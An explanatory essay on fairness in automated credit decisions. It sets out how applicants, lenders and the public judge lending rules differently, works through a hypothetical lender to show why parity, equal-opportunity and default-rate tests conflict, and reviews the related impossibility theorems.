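# Fair to whom? Conflicts between applicants, lenders and society in automated credit decisions

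## What does it mean for a lending decision to be fair to someone?

Credit scoring ranks loan applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. Lenders use it to decide who gets a loan and on what terms, often without anyone reading the application first. These decisions affect the applicant, the lender and other people who never meet either of them. A lending rule that is good for one of them can be bad for another.

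A bank's system might recommend loans for many socially deprived applicants, meaning people from a group whose low income, wealth or credit history reflects social disadvantage. One director might call the recommendations social justice because lenders turned these families away for years, while credit helped other families acquire houses and businesses. Another might call them a danger to the bank because more of the loans will go unpaid and somebody will have to cover the losses.

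Published work supports both directors. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), which uses mortgage lending as its example, allows a rule to favour disadvantaged applicants "even when they have a somewhat higher probability of default", to make the distribution more just. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) describes a core tension in consumer credit between lenders' need to price by risk to make a profit and society's need for equitable access to credit.

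The directors may agree on every number, though. One is talking about fairness to applicants, and the other about what happens to the bank and the people whose money it lends. "This process is fair" is incomplete, just as "the station is close" is incomplete until someone adds what it is close to. A fairness claim has to specify whom the process is fair to and by what standard.

COMPAS is a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the rancour over COMPAS to people not saying clearly how they were assessing fairness. They propose a checklist for analysing fairness claims, which includes the theory behind the claim, whom the fairness is meant to protect, and who or what could violate it.

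Saying whom a decision should be fair to is not enough, because people also disagree about the standard of fairness. *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures* (Genovesi, Mönig and colleagues, 2023) lists three standards that management researchers apply to outcomes: people should receive according to what they contribute, equally, or according to need. In lending, the first would favour the applicants most likely to repay, the second would favour lending to an equal share of each group, and the third would favour the applicants who have the least. The paper also lists standards for procedures, such as consistency, accurate information and a chance to appeal. A lender can meet all the procedural standards and still produce an outcome that fails the standard of need.

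*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) assesses fairness mathematically by calculating how much each group of applicants gains or loses under a lending policy, then applying a function that rates how unequal those results are. The choice of function depends on the theory of justice. On this account, judging whether a policy is fair requires looking at how outcomes are distributed across people, not only at how accurate the predictions are.

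### How a lender reaches a decision

Genovesi and colleagues describe how banks in Germany decide on small personal loans, typically between 1,000 and 80,000 euros, which people take out for a car, furniture or a wedding. The bank asks for the applicant's address, income, employment status and living situation and enters the answers into its own simple scoring program. It may also ask permission to consult a credit agency, a firm that keeps records of people's borrowing. The German agency Schufa lists among its factors the number of times a person has moved house, their credit cards, their online purchases on account, their existing loans and any payments they have missed. A bank clerk then makes the decision with the help of the assessment. Sometimes the bank approves the loan but charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk.

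Applicants with no borrowing history are a problem for this method. *Cracking the Credit Code*, from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, maps 448 firms that build scores from other data, such as transactions, behaviour and digital footprints.

The credit score is a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. It comes from a statistical model that developers fit to past loans. The record of each loan pairs what the lender knew about the borrower at the start with what happened afterwards, and developers adjust the model until its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, write the score as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), where X is the applicant's data, y = 1 means that the applicant repays, and y = 0 means default.

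There are at least three reasons not to take such a score for a neutral fact about a person:

- Lenders usually learn about repayment only from the people they accepted. As *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes, the model therefore learns from one population and the lender applies it to a wider one.
- Past records have a history of their own. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), which works with US credit-score data, warns that scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality. A score could forecast default accurately and still pass an old disadvantage on.
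- Deleting race or sex from the data does less than one might hope. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows how many features, each only faintly related to group membership, can together identify the group with high accuracy.

Next the lender needs a cut-off, the score at or above which it approves applications. Where the cut-off belongs depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Classification* gives the general result: if both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold is a probability of one half, and if wrongly saying yes costs more, the threshold should rise. For a lender the arithmetic is short. Suppose a repaid loan earns it G, a default costs it L, and the applicant repays with probability p. The expected gain is p × G and the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. The two are equal when

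p = L / (G + L).

This is the break-even point, above which a loan makes money on average and below which it loses money. The formula does not include what the loan does for the borrower. If the lender's G and L are the same, an applicant with much to gain from a loan and one with little to gain face the same break-even point.

Months or years after making a loan, the lender finds out whether the borrower repays or defaults, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

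### Who the parties are

A party, or stakeholder, is anyone whose interests a lending decision affects. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) outlines what the main ones want. The bank wants a net profit and the applicant wants a loan. The community wants its residents to have credit, but it also wants few foreclosures.

"The bank" here means many people, including depositors who keep their savings there and investors who own its shares or have lent it money, and who stand to lose when it makes losses. Other borrowers also have a stake, since a lender that loses money on some loans may respond by charging more for the rest or lending less. So the second director in the dispute above might be speaking for a shareholder with a large income or for a pensioner with a savings account, and it would be worth asking which.

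The people who supply the money are easier to see in some lending, such as on Kiva, a platform where individuals fund small loans to borrowers around the world. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports workshops in which one participant recalled lenders who lost money and had not understood that they could. The participant was not sure whether this was a fairness issue, but thought that from the lenders' side it probably was.

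Research on algorithmic fairness has mostly looked at fairness to applicants. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that researchers try to make lending fair to loan applicants but spend no effort on making it fair to banks. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* lists the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the community as possible stakeholders but, for simplicity, considers only the applicants. This focus may be justified, since someone can have an interest in a decision without having a claim to fairness in it. But a test designed around applicants doesn't establish whether a lending rule is fair to anyone else.

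Applicants are also more than one party. Some will get the loan and repay it, some will get it and default, and some will be refused.

### Four outcomes and three tests

A decision to approve or refuse a loan has four possible outcomes. The decision is accurate if the lender approves someone who repays or refuses someone who would have defaulted. A false approval is a loan to someone who then defaults, and a false rejection is the refusal of someone who would have repaid.

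Wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one harm applicants and lenders in different ways. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, an applicant who is wrongly refused misses a chance to improve their social and economic position, while one who gets a loan they cannot repay ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow later. The lender loses money on a false approval, but on a false rejection it only misses out on a profit, which never appears in its accounts.

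Many papers call a false approval a "false positive" and a false rejection a "false negative". These labels fit when "positive" means "will repay", as it does for Kozodoi and colleagues. The labels may be swapped when a model predicts default instead, so the convention is worth checking in every paper.

Researchers have proposed many statistical tests of fairness between groups. Kozodoi and colleagues sort them into three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency. This section uses one simple test from each.

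Equal approval rates means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates across groups. It ignores who repays, so it is easy to check but also easy to satisfy badly. Mulligan and colleagues imagine a model that accepts 80% of men on their merits. For each woman, the operator draws a random number from one to ten and rejects her if it is nine or ten. Both sexes have an acceptance rate of 80%, but no woman's application affects her result. Kozodoi and colleagues object from the lender's side that the strict form of the test can reduce predictive performance so much that the business becomes unsustainable.

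Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and asks whether the lender approves the same share of them in each group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

Equal opportunity compares groups only among applicants who would repay. It is half of what Kozodoi and colleagues call separation, which also compares groups among applicants who would default. Equal opportunity is appealing because it protects the applicants with the strongest complaint against a refusal. But to calculate it, a lender must know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. The lender has no repayment record for those people, so in practice it has to estimate the number.

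Equal default rates, or predictive parity, starts from the loans that the lender made. Among approved borrowers, the same share of each group should default:

P(default | approved, group A) = P(default | approved, group B).

A lender can check this from its own records, but the test leaves out everyone the lender refused. A bank that approved only a few very safe applicants from a deprived group could therefore pass it.

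When groups differ in how often they repay, these tests generally conflict. They also compare one group of applicants with another without considering the lender's profit or loss, which matters for the two directors. Even equal default rates, which may sound like a test of the lender's finances, would be satisfied by a lender heading for insolvency because 40% of its loans failed in both groups. Mulligan and colleagues suggest reading such criteria as measures of particular kinds of unfairness that a reasonable system should avoid, and they warn against treating any of them as sufficient for fairness.

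### A lender with 2,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, the socially deprived group. Its score sorts applicants into three bands. The score is accurate in the sense that people in the same band are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

| Band | Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
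| High | 95% | 600 | 200 |
| Middle | 85% | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 70% | 100 | 500 |

All loans are the same size and carry the same interest rate. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 4, so the lender breaks even when 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%, of loans are repaid. A loan in the high band earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 units on average. A loan in the middle band earns 0.25, and a loan in the low band loses 0.5.

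The lender sets one cut-off for everybody, an 80% chance of repayment. It approves the high and middle bands and refuses the low band. If people repay exactly in line with their chances, the four outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repays | 825 | 445 |
| Approved and defaults (false approval) | 75 | 55 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false rejection) | 70 | 350 |
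| Refused, would have defaulted | 30 | 150 |

A real lender could fill in only the top two rows.

The rule approves 90% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails the test of equal approval rates by 40 percentage points. It also fails equal opportunity, because the lender approves 92.2% of the people who would repay in group A (825 of 895) and 56.0% in group B (445 of 795). It fails equal default rates by much less, with 8.3% of approved borrowers defaulting in group A (75 of 900) and 11.0% in group B (55 of 500).

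That last gap arises, even though the lender held both groups to the same cut-off, because two thirds of A's approved borrowers are in the high band, against two fifths of B's. Applicants in the same band get the same answer whichever group they belong to, so the lender has not been more lenient with B. The rule fully meets the standard that people with equal chances of repaying should get equal treatment, but it fails all three group tests.

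Under this rule, the lender earns 1,270 units from 1,270 repaid loans and loses 520 on 130 defaults, leaving a surplus of 750. No other rule based on these bands would earn the lender more, because this one approves applicants in every band that is profitable on average and in none that loses money.

The two directors disagree only about loans in the low band, where five out of six applicants belong to group B. Each of these loans would cost the lender half a unit on average. But 420 of the 600 people in that band would have repaid, and the lender cannot tell them from the 180 who would not.

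## What does each party to a loan count as fair?

The 420 people in the low band who would have repaid could each complain that the lender turned away a good borrower. The lender could reply that lending to the whole band would have lost it money. Both would be right, because the complaint concerns only people who would have repaid, while the lender is also counting those who would have defaulted.

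In *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, a conference tutorial, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2018) described the many mathematical criteria for a fair model as "laden with values and politics". He connected the criteria with the people who would care about them. When a tool labels criminal defendants as high or low risk, the decision-maker wants to know how many of the people with a high-risk label will go on to reoffend. A defendant wants to know the chance of wrongly getting a high-risk label. Society might ask whether the people selected are a balanced mix, though that question fits hiring better than criminal justice.

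If he is right, two people who argue about which test is correct may really disagree about whose question matters.

### Five parties and one cut-off

The same idea applies to the lender with 2,000 applicants. The figures below all come from its single cut-off of an 80% chance of repayment.

| Party | What the party might ask | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | What share of my loans default? | 8.3% | 11.0% |
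| Applicant who would repay | How likely is the lender to refuse me? | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Applicant who would default | How likely is the lender to approve me? | 71.4% | 26.8% |
| Better-off applicant | How much does the lender earn on a loan to someone like me? | 0.58 units | 0.45 units |
| The public | What share of each group gets a loan? | 90% | 50% |

A lender has no obvious reason to want default rates to be equal across the two groups, though this may seem like the lender's test. The comparison between groups matters to someone other than the lender. If defaults in group A rose until they matched group B's 11.0%, the lender would pass the test, but its surplus would fall from 750 units to 630.

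This may partly explain why there is so little research on fairness to lenders. Ekstrand and colleagues, who observed that researchers work on fairness to applicants and not on fairness to banks, also point out that the parties to a search engine or recommender system may have no interest in fairness as such and may simply want the best result for themselves. The same applies to lending. The organisation running the system then imposes fairness, because of its own mission or because a regulator or a campaign group demands it. So the table above shows which outcome each party has reason to watch, but turning any of those outcomes into a standard of fairness takes a further argument.

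Applicants who would repay have the clearest grievance, and the equal opportunity test addresses it. But no applicant can show that they would repay, and the 180 people in the low band who would have defaulted could make the same complaint just as sincerely.

It's harder to say what an applicant who would default should count as fair. This person wants the money as much as anyone on the day of the application, but two years later might wish that the lender had refused. One could describe group A's defaulters as luckier, since a larger share of them got a loan, or group B's as better protected. Which description is right depends on what the loan did for them, and these shares don't measure that.

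Better-off applicants, meaning those with good incomes and clean records, get approved under almost any rule, so they have more reason to look at the price of a loan than at the approval tests. At the same interest rate, a high-band loan earns the lender three times as much on average as a middle-band loan. A high-band borrower could say that they are paying for other people's defaults. Ekstrand and colleagues mention two principles from the economics of sharing goods that conflict here. The reward principle allows people to receive more if they contribute more, which would mean cheaper credit for the safest borrowers. The compensation principle gives extra consideration to people who face higher costs, which would favour the deprived applicant.

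The public is the least clearly defined of the five parties. It might care about both who gets credit and who deals with the consequences when loans go wrong, and requiring equal approval rates addresses only the first. The public includes taxpayers, neighbours of repossessed houses and campaigners for financial inclusion, and I see no single row of the table that would satisfy them all.

### How hard it is to turn a refusal into an approval

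All these questions concern the day of the decision. But people who are turned down can apply again, and they may care a lot about how much they would have to change to be approved.

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) propose a separate standard, under which refused women should need the same effort on average to get approved as refused men. They start from a model that approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above a threshold. For each applicant below it, they look for the set of changes that would lead to approval with the least effort, such as a higher income, a smaller loan or less debt, and weight each change by its difficulty. In their simplest example, one of two similar applicants needs $200 more income to be approved, while the other needs $400. If the second kind of applicant is usually a woman, the model treats women worse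 in a way that approval rates do not show.

They tested this on 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. Women and men repaid at almost the same rate, 93.1% and 93.2%, and had similar credit scores. They trained models to meet several of the usual group tests, including equal approval rates. Under each model, rejected women were still further from the approval threshold than rejected men.

One applicant in the paper has an income of $92,000 and a credit score of 662. The method suggests five routes to approval, all of which include a second person to share the mortgage. One route also involves raising the credit score by about 13 points, earning $25,000 more and borrowing slightly less. Finding a second person could be the hardest part for someone who lives alone and has no relative with a decent income.

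The result calls for caution because the data contain only mortgages that lenders had granted, so the "refused" women are women whom the model would have refused. The size of the gap also varied a lot across the five runs. It averaged 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.093, on a scale from 0 (the two groups' efforts have the same distribution) to 1 (the distributions do not overlap at all). The researchers also did not ask any applicants whether they would find equal effort fairer.

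Reducing the gap also affects other parties. Adding a penalty for unequal effort when training the model cut the gap by more than half, with little change in accuracy. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model may have tightened its standard for borderline applicants, in which case some people who would have got a loan were refused. A version that allows for one change causing another, as when a higher income lowers someone's ratio of debt to income, removed over 90% of the gap but increased the lender's losses.

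In the worked example, every refused applicant is in the same band, ten percentage points below the cut-off, so refused applicants in groups A and B need to raise their scores by the same amount. That might take more effort for group B if the things that raise a score are harder to get for people with little money.

### Thirty people judge a credit model

So far this is a theory of what people in each position would care about. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people with no AI training to make the choice as potential loan applicants.

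Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a model that classified people as good or bad credit risks. The model used the German Credit Dataset, an old set of 1,000 loan records that researchers use very often. Participants picked the features they did not want the model to discriminate on. For each feature, they then chose a fairness test or made up their own, and decided how much unfairness they would accept. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them, because earlier work had found that people think a system is fairer when it decides in their favour.

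The main analysis covers 26 of the 30 people. On average they wanted to protect about six features, many more than the two or three that specialists usually examine in this dataset. The most common choices were gender and being a foreign worker, with 21 people each, and age, with 20. But 15 people also objected to the model treating applicants differently based on whether they had a registered telephone, and 12 picked the number of dependants.

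Nobody chose equal approval rates. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, with 31 of the 128 choices. In this study, that meant the model gives the same answer when one fact about an applicant, such as their age, is changed and everything else stays the same. Participants chose equal opportunity 20 times and designed their own test 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones. The reported counts leave at most three choices for equal default rates, the test closest to the lender's question.

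This fits the theory only partly. Equal opportunity, the test for applicants who would repay, got some support and was part of several of the combined tests. But the participants' favourite question was whether the model would treat the same person differently if one irrelevant fact about them changed, which doesn't really match any row in the table above.

In the worked example, the lender's answer depends only on the band, so it passes the test that these participants chose most often but fails all three group tests. Someone who thinks the lender is unfair to group B would have to explain what the first test leaves out, perhaps the reason half of group B is in the low band to begin with.

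Participants also accepted only small deviations from fairness. When they applied counterfactual fairness to age, they accepted an average deviation of 6%. For foreign workers, they often chose equalised odds, which compares approval rates between groups separately for people with good credit and people with bad credit, and they accepted an average deviation of 3.2%. Luo and colleagues contrast these limits with the 10% that AI developers commonly allow and a legal benchmark of 20%. The percentages are not all directly comparable because each test measures something different, but they give little reason to think participants would tolerate the worked example's 36-point gap in equal opportunity.

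Twenty of the 26 participants used different tests for different features, so I doubt that applicants as a group have one standard that a researcher could discover and give to a bank.

People do not always argue from the position that a study gives them. The four people left out of the main analysis were recruited as applicants, but their view was close to a lender's. They thought a fair model was one that used the right information to judge what a person could afford, and one of them remarked that a bank's main objective is not a matter of morality only. Luo and colleagues had a good reason to leave them out, since the study was about judging outcomes and these four were judging what went into the model. Another participant, who stayed in the analysis, began reasoning as "the bank owner" and wanted to check the salary or savings of an applicant with many dependants.

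It also wasn't quite their real position. Sixteen of the 30 participants had never applied for a loan, 19 were between 20 and 30 years old, and none had money at stake. The study is good evidence that people without technical training can reason about these tests in some detail, but it doesn't show how many applicants in general would agree with the participants, or what someone would choose the day after being refused a loan.

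Individual preferences also leave the question of what to do when they differ. In Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, the same group had worked on a procedure for this, whose name stands for explaining, asking, reviewing and negotiating. People without AI expertise learn what the tests measure, state their preferences and then negotiate over which features and tests to use. The later paper is fairly cautious about the approach: negotiation is hard to do with large numbers of people, it can end in deadlock, and it does nothing about prejudices that the negotiators share. There is a further problem for lending. If a group of applicants reaches agreement, it has still not agreed anything with the bank. (Formal methods for weighing the parties' views against each other come later.)

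### What lenders mean by fair

People on the lending side gave different answers. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a researcher interviewed 25 executives, data scientists, investors and research partners of financial technology companies. The companies use machine learning and data such as mobile phone records to lend to people in low- and middle-income countries, many of whom have no bank account.

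Most interviewees either did not consider fairness when designing their models or thought a model was fair if its inputs did not include the applicant's gender. Some said their product was fair because it reached people whom banks ignored. On that view, each additional loan makes the system fairer, whoever gets it. Nobody defined fairness as giving men and women the same chance of a loan, and several thought it was not a lender's job to correct social inequalities.

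The chief executive who put this view most sharply was committed to his company's social mission, had studied philosophy and knew that women in his markets received fewer and smaller loans than men. But he was irritated by "social justice warriors", who in his view expect lenders to hand out loans equally and take responsibility for economic injustice. He would call a model biased if its errors about women consistently went in the same direction. He argued that women in those countries have less money on average, so a lower score for them can be accurate. He added that lending to people who cannot repay can harm them.

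His definition of bias is what Narayanan's tutorial calls statistical bias, the difference between an estimate's average and the true value. Another writer's notes on the tutorial, also titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), include a warning about this definition. Scores from COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, were unbiased as predictions of rearrest, but being rearrested is not the same as reoffending. A similar problem arises in credit. Suppose a lender gives risky-looking borrowers short loans at high interest and many default. The score predicted the defaults correctly, but the same people might have repaid on easier terms.

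Only one interviewee described a numerical test that her company used. It compares the losses on loans to each group of customers with the revenue from those loans. If a group brings in a lot of revenue relative to its risk, the company is charging the group too much and should adjust that group's interest rates.

By this test, the lender in the worked example treats the borrowers in group A unfairly, which is an odd result. Defaults in group A cost the lender 300 units against revenue of 825, a ratio of 36%, while those in group B cost 220 against 445, or 49%. Group A's borrowers therefore pay more relative to the losses they cause. Here a lender has turned the better-off applicant's complaint about prices into a policy. The calculation leaves out the 500 refused applicants in group B because they produced neither revenue nor losses.

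It is unclear how well these 25 people represent their industry. The researcher invited more than 160, and those who accepted may have been more willing than most to discuss fairness. A majority were based in the United States rather than in the countries where the companies lend. Several also said that investors' targets for growth and profit limited what they could do. When a lender under that pressure says that accuracy is what fairness requires, this may be a considered opinion or just the standard the company can afford. Interviews alone can't show which it is, and I suspect the interviewees couldn't always tell either.

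### Kiva, where the lender is a person

As of early 2026, 2.1 million people had lent $2.4 billion through Kiva to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries. The most common contribution is $25. Local organisations, which Kiva calls lending partners, help borrowers apply. About 96% of the money is repaid.

The fairness problem on Kiva differs from the one in credit scoring because lenders choose from a huge number of requests, and the site's search results and recommendations influence which ones they see. An algorithm could therefore be unfair to a borrower by rarely showing their request. According to *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), Kiva wants both more transactions in total and a more even spread of money among borrowers. These aims can conflict, because the quickest way to get more loans funded might be to show lenders the kind of borrower they already like.

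For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at a US university about recommender systems in general, then asked them to imagine lending on Kiva with recommendations designed to be fair to borrowers. Very few had thought about fairness to the people or products being recommended. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them. Some still felt manipulated by the idea of a site quietly steering them towards choices that met its definition of fairness, and several wanted to be told about it and decide for themselves.

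I find the participants' change of mind more informative than their opinions. If a few minutes of conversation can give people a view about fairness to another party, a survey without that conversation may mostly record that they hadn't thought about it. But the participants were students, not Kiva lenders, and the researchers do not claim that the findings apply more widely.

Other research has concentrated on Kiva's staff. *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), by Jessie Smith and colleagues, examined the different ideas of fairness that Kiva employees bring to their work. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* followed this up with three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025. The nine participants came from five departments. Some dealt mostly with lenders and others with the local partners. The researchers asked them to design search results and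 emails that would be as fair as possible to borrowers or to lenders, and then asked which choices would benefit one side and disadvantage the other.

One employee gave the clearest example of a conflict between parties in any of these studies. If a borrower never repays a loan, the outcome may still have been good for the borrower, but the lender and the lending partner may not feel that the deal was fair. For example, a 2022 request on Kiva was for $775 to buy medicines and hygiene products. Such a loan could help the borrower a great deal even if they never repaid it and the lender recorded it as a false approval. It could also leave them in debt to a local organisation whose help they will need again, and we can't tell from the employee's remark how often either happens.

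Other participants doubted that lenders' and borrowers' interests were so different, because lenders who have a good experience lend again, and more borrowers get money in future. One saw persuading lenders and partners to return as a way of serving borrowers. The measures that the groups chose most often reflected this view: how many visitors became regular lenders, and how many requests close to their deadline or target got funded.

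That argument has some force, but it replaces one conflict with another. Keeping lenders content helps future borrowers but may disadvantage a current applicant whose request looks risky or unappealing and so stays near the bottom of the page. One employee acknowledged that the site can't persuade more people to lend without favoring some loans over others.

The staff disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One suggested moving requests around like stalls at a farmers' market, so that everybody gets a good position at some point. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what is fair instead of giving them the tools to decide. A clear photograph of a smiling face probably attracts money, which one participant thought was unfair to the other borrowers on the page. But photographs also help lenders see the borrower as a person, which the staff considered important.

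No lenders or borrowers took part in the workshops, so the researchers relied on employees to speak for both. They had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers in dozens of countries would have raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) objects to this sort of arrangement in general. It argues that when designers decide what counts as a social good and consult others only to evaluate the result, the designers' values take priority, however well they know their users. It calls for the people affected to share in the decisions from the start.

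For lending, the most serious gap is that none of these studies set out to recruit borrowers who had defaulted. The chief executive thinks that a loan these borrowers cannot repay harms them, and the Kiva employee thinks that it may have done them good, but nobody had asked the borrowers themselves.

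## Why can one lending rule not pass every test of fairness?

The lender with 2,000 applicants uses a single cut-off that fails the tests of equal approval rates, equal opportunity and equal default rates. It might hope to find one rule that addresses each party's concerns about a loan, and it could try to fix these failures one at a time.

### Two attempts at a repair

Suppose the lender first tries to equalize approval rates without changing its decisions for group A. It approves 900 people in A and 500 in B, so it needs to approve another 400 in B. Everyone in B's high and middle bands already gets a loan, so the 400 must come from the 500 people in the low band. They all have the same 70% chance of repaying and the lender can't rank them, so it chooses 400 of them at random.

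Approval rates are now 90% in both groups, and equal opportunity is almost satisfied too. But 120 of the 400 new borrowers default. This raises B's default rate from 11.0% to 19.4%, more than twice A's, and the lender's surplus falls from 750 units to 550.

Now suppose the lender aims for equal default rates instead. Two thirds of A's approved borrowers are in the high band and one third are in the middle band. The lender can match this mix in B by approving all 200 high-band applicants but only 100 of the 300 in the middle band. Of the 300 borrowers approved in B, 25 default, which is 8.3%, the same as in A. But the lender has turned away 200 people from the deprived group who each had an 85% chance of repaying, and it forgoes the 50 units their loans would have earned.

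| | One cut-off for everybody | Equal approval rates | Equal default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved, A and B | 90% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 90% and 30% |
| Would-be repayers approved, A and B | 92.2% and 56.0% | 92.2% and 91.2% | 92.2% and 34.6% |
| Approved borrowers who default, A and B | 8.3% and 11.0% | 8.3% and 19.4% | 8.3% and 8.3% |
| Lender's surplus | 750 | 550 | 700 |
| Who can complain | The 350 low-band applicants in B who would have repaid | A's 100 low-band applicants; the 100 people in B who lost the draw; the lender | The 200 middle-band applicants in B whom the lender now refuses; the lender |

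A complaint can be comparative, meaning that someone with no better claim was treated better, or non-comparative, meaning that the treatment was bad regardless of how anyone else was treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds and leaves open whether non-comparative complaints are really about fairness.

The 100 low-band applicants in group A can complain only about how they are treated compared with group B. The original rule refused them as well, so the repair has not made them worse off. But 400 people with exactly the same chance of repaying now get loans because they belong to group B. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a principle that seems to support this complaint. They hold that a decision rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects under it. If the chance of repaying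 is the only such feature, A's low-band applicants should not have a zero chance of a loan while B's have an 80% chance. Someone who thinks that past exclusion from credit also justifies unequal outcomes could accept the principle and still defend the draw.

The lender can't settle this complaint by including A's low-band applicants in the draw. If they had the same 80% chance, A's approval rate would rise to 98% and the two groups' rates would differ again. The lender can equalize approval rates and treat low-band applicants from both groups equally only if it approves all of them.

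### The arithmetic behind the conflict

For either group, let *a* be the share of applicants the lender approves and *p* the share who would repay. Let V be the share of approved loans that borrowers repay and T the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves. There are two ways to count the people who get a loan and repay it. One can start from the approved applicants and keep those who repay, or start from the would-be repayers and keep those with a loan. The answers must match:

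a × V = p × T.

In group B under the original cut-off, 50% × 89% and 79.5% × 56.0% both come to 44.5%.

Equal approval rates require the same *a* in both groups, equal default rates require the same V, and equal opportunity requires the same T. If all three are the same, *p* must be too. But *p* is 89.5% in group A and 79.5% in group B, so no rule that produces even one repaid loan can pass all three tests. Even a lender that could identify every would-be repayer, and approved only them, would fail the test of equal approval rates, because it would approve 89.5% of group A and 79.5% of group B.

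Another version of the arithmetic brings in the people who would default. The share of a group that gets a loan and defaults is a × (1 − V). Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who would default, and replacing *a* with p × T / V gives

share of would-be defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T.

For group B, the three terms are 0.795/0.205, 0.11/0.89 and 0.560. Their product is 26.8%, which matches the approval rate among B's would-be defaulters (55 of 205).

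The lender's choice of rule affects V and T, but p/(1 − p) depends on who applies. This ratio is about 8.5 in group A and 3.9 in group B. So even if the lender equalised default rates and achieved equal opportunity, would-be defaulters in A would be 2.2 times as likely to get a loan as those in B.

### Two theorems about risk scores

The formula for would-be defaulters comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which uses it to help explain the dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk tool. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The tool's developer replied that similar shares of the Black and white defendants given that label went on to reoffend. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova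 showed that when base rates differ this much, a label that is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

A "positive" in that paper is a defendant labeled high-risk, while here it is an approved applicant, but the algebra is the same. The result does not hold if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for three conditions on the scores themselves, before a lender sets a cut-off. The first, calibration within groups, means that among people with a score of 70%, for example, 70% of each group repay. The other two, called balance, require that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or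 the groups have the same base rate of repayment.

Their model assumes that the true chance of the outcome is known for every combination of features, and that group membership adds no further information. The conflict arises even under these favorable assumptions, so a lender can't expect to avoid it by estimating those chances more accurately.

The score in the worked example is calibrated, because people in the same band repay at the same rate in both groups, but it isn't balanced. Would-be repayers average 90.2% in group A and 80.8% in group B, while would-be defaulters average 83.6% in A and 74.5% in B. So even without any error in the scoring, would-be defaulters in A look safer, on average, than would-be repayers in B.

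Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that uses only averages. Let *r* be the average score of would-be repayers and *d* that of would-be defaulters, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. If the score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its *p*, so p = p × r + (1 − p) × d. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p(A) − p(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (r − d).

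If the base rates differ, r − d must be 1, where r is the average score of applicants who would repay and d is the average score of those who would default. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone who would repay must have a score of 1 and everyone who would default a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

Smola and Smola also prove more broadly that passing a finite list of tests never certifies a model as fair, because some further test will fail whenever the groups' data differ. This result is less alarming than it sounds because their definition of a test includes almost any average that differs between two groups. If applicants in group B lived further from the nearest branch on average, that would count as a failed test, though few people would call it unfair in itself.

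### How close can a rule come?

The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate equality requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This leaves open how close to equal is close enough.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, searched for combinations of error rates and predictive values that satisfy Chouldechova's formula in both groups and differ between the groups by no more than a chosen margin. With a margin of five percentage points, they found many such combinations, provided the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The base rates in the worked example differ by ten points, which is well within that range.

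They also looked at real data, including 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese lender, where the outcome rate was 20.9% for women and 24.2% for men. They could find a selection of any size that met their limits on all three measures. In diabetes data from Bangladesh, where the rates for the two sexes were 45 percentage points apart, this worked only for selections of 5% to 10% of the patients.

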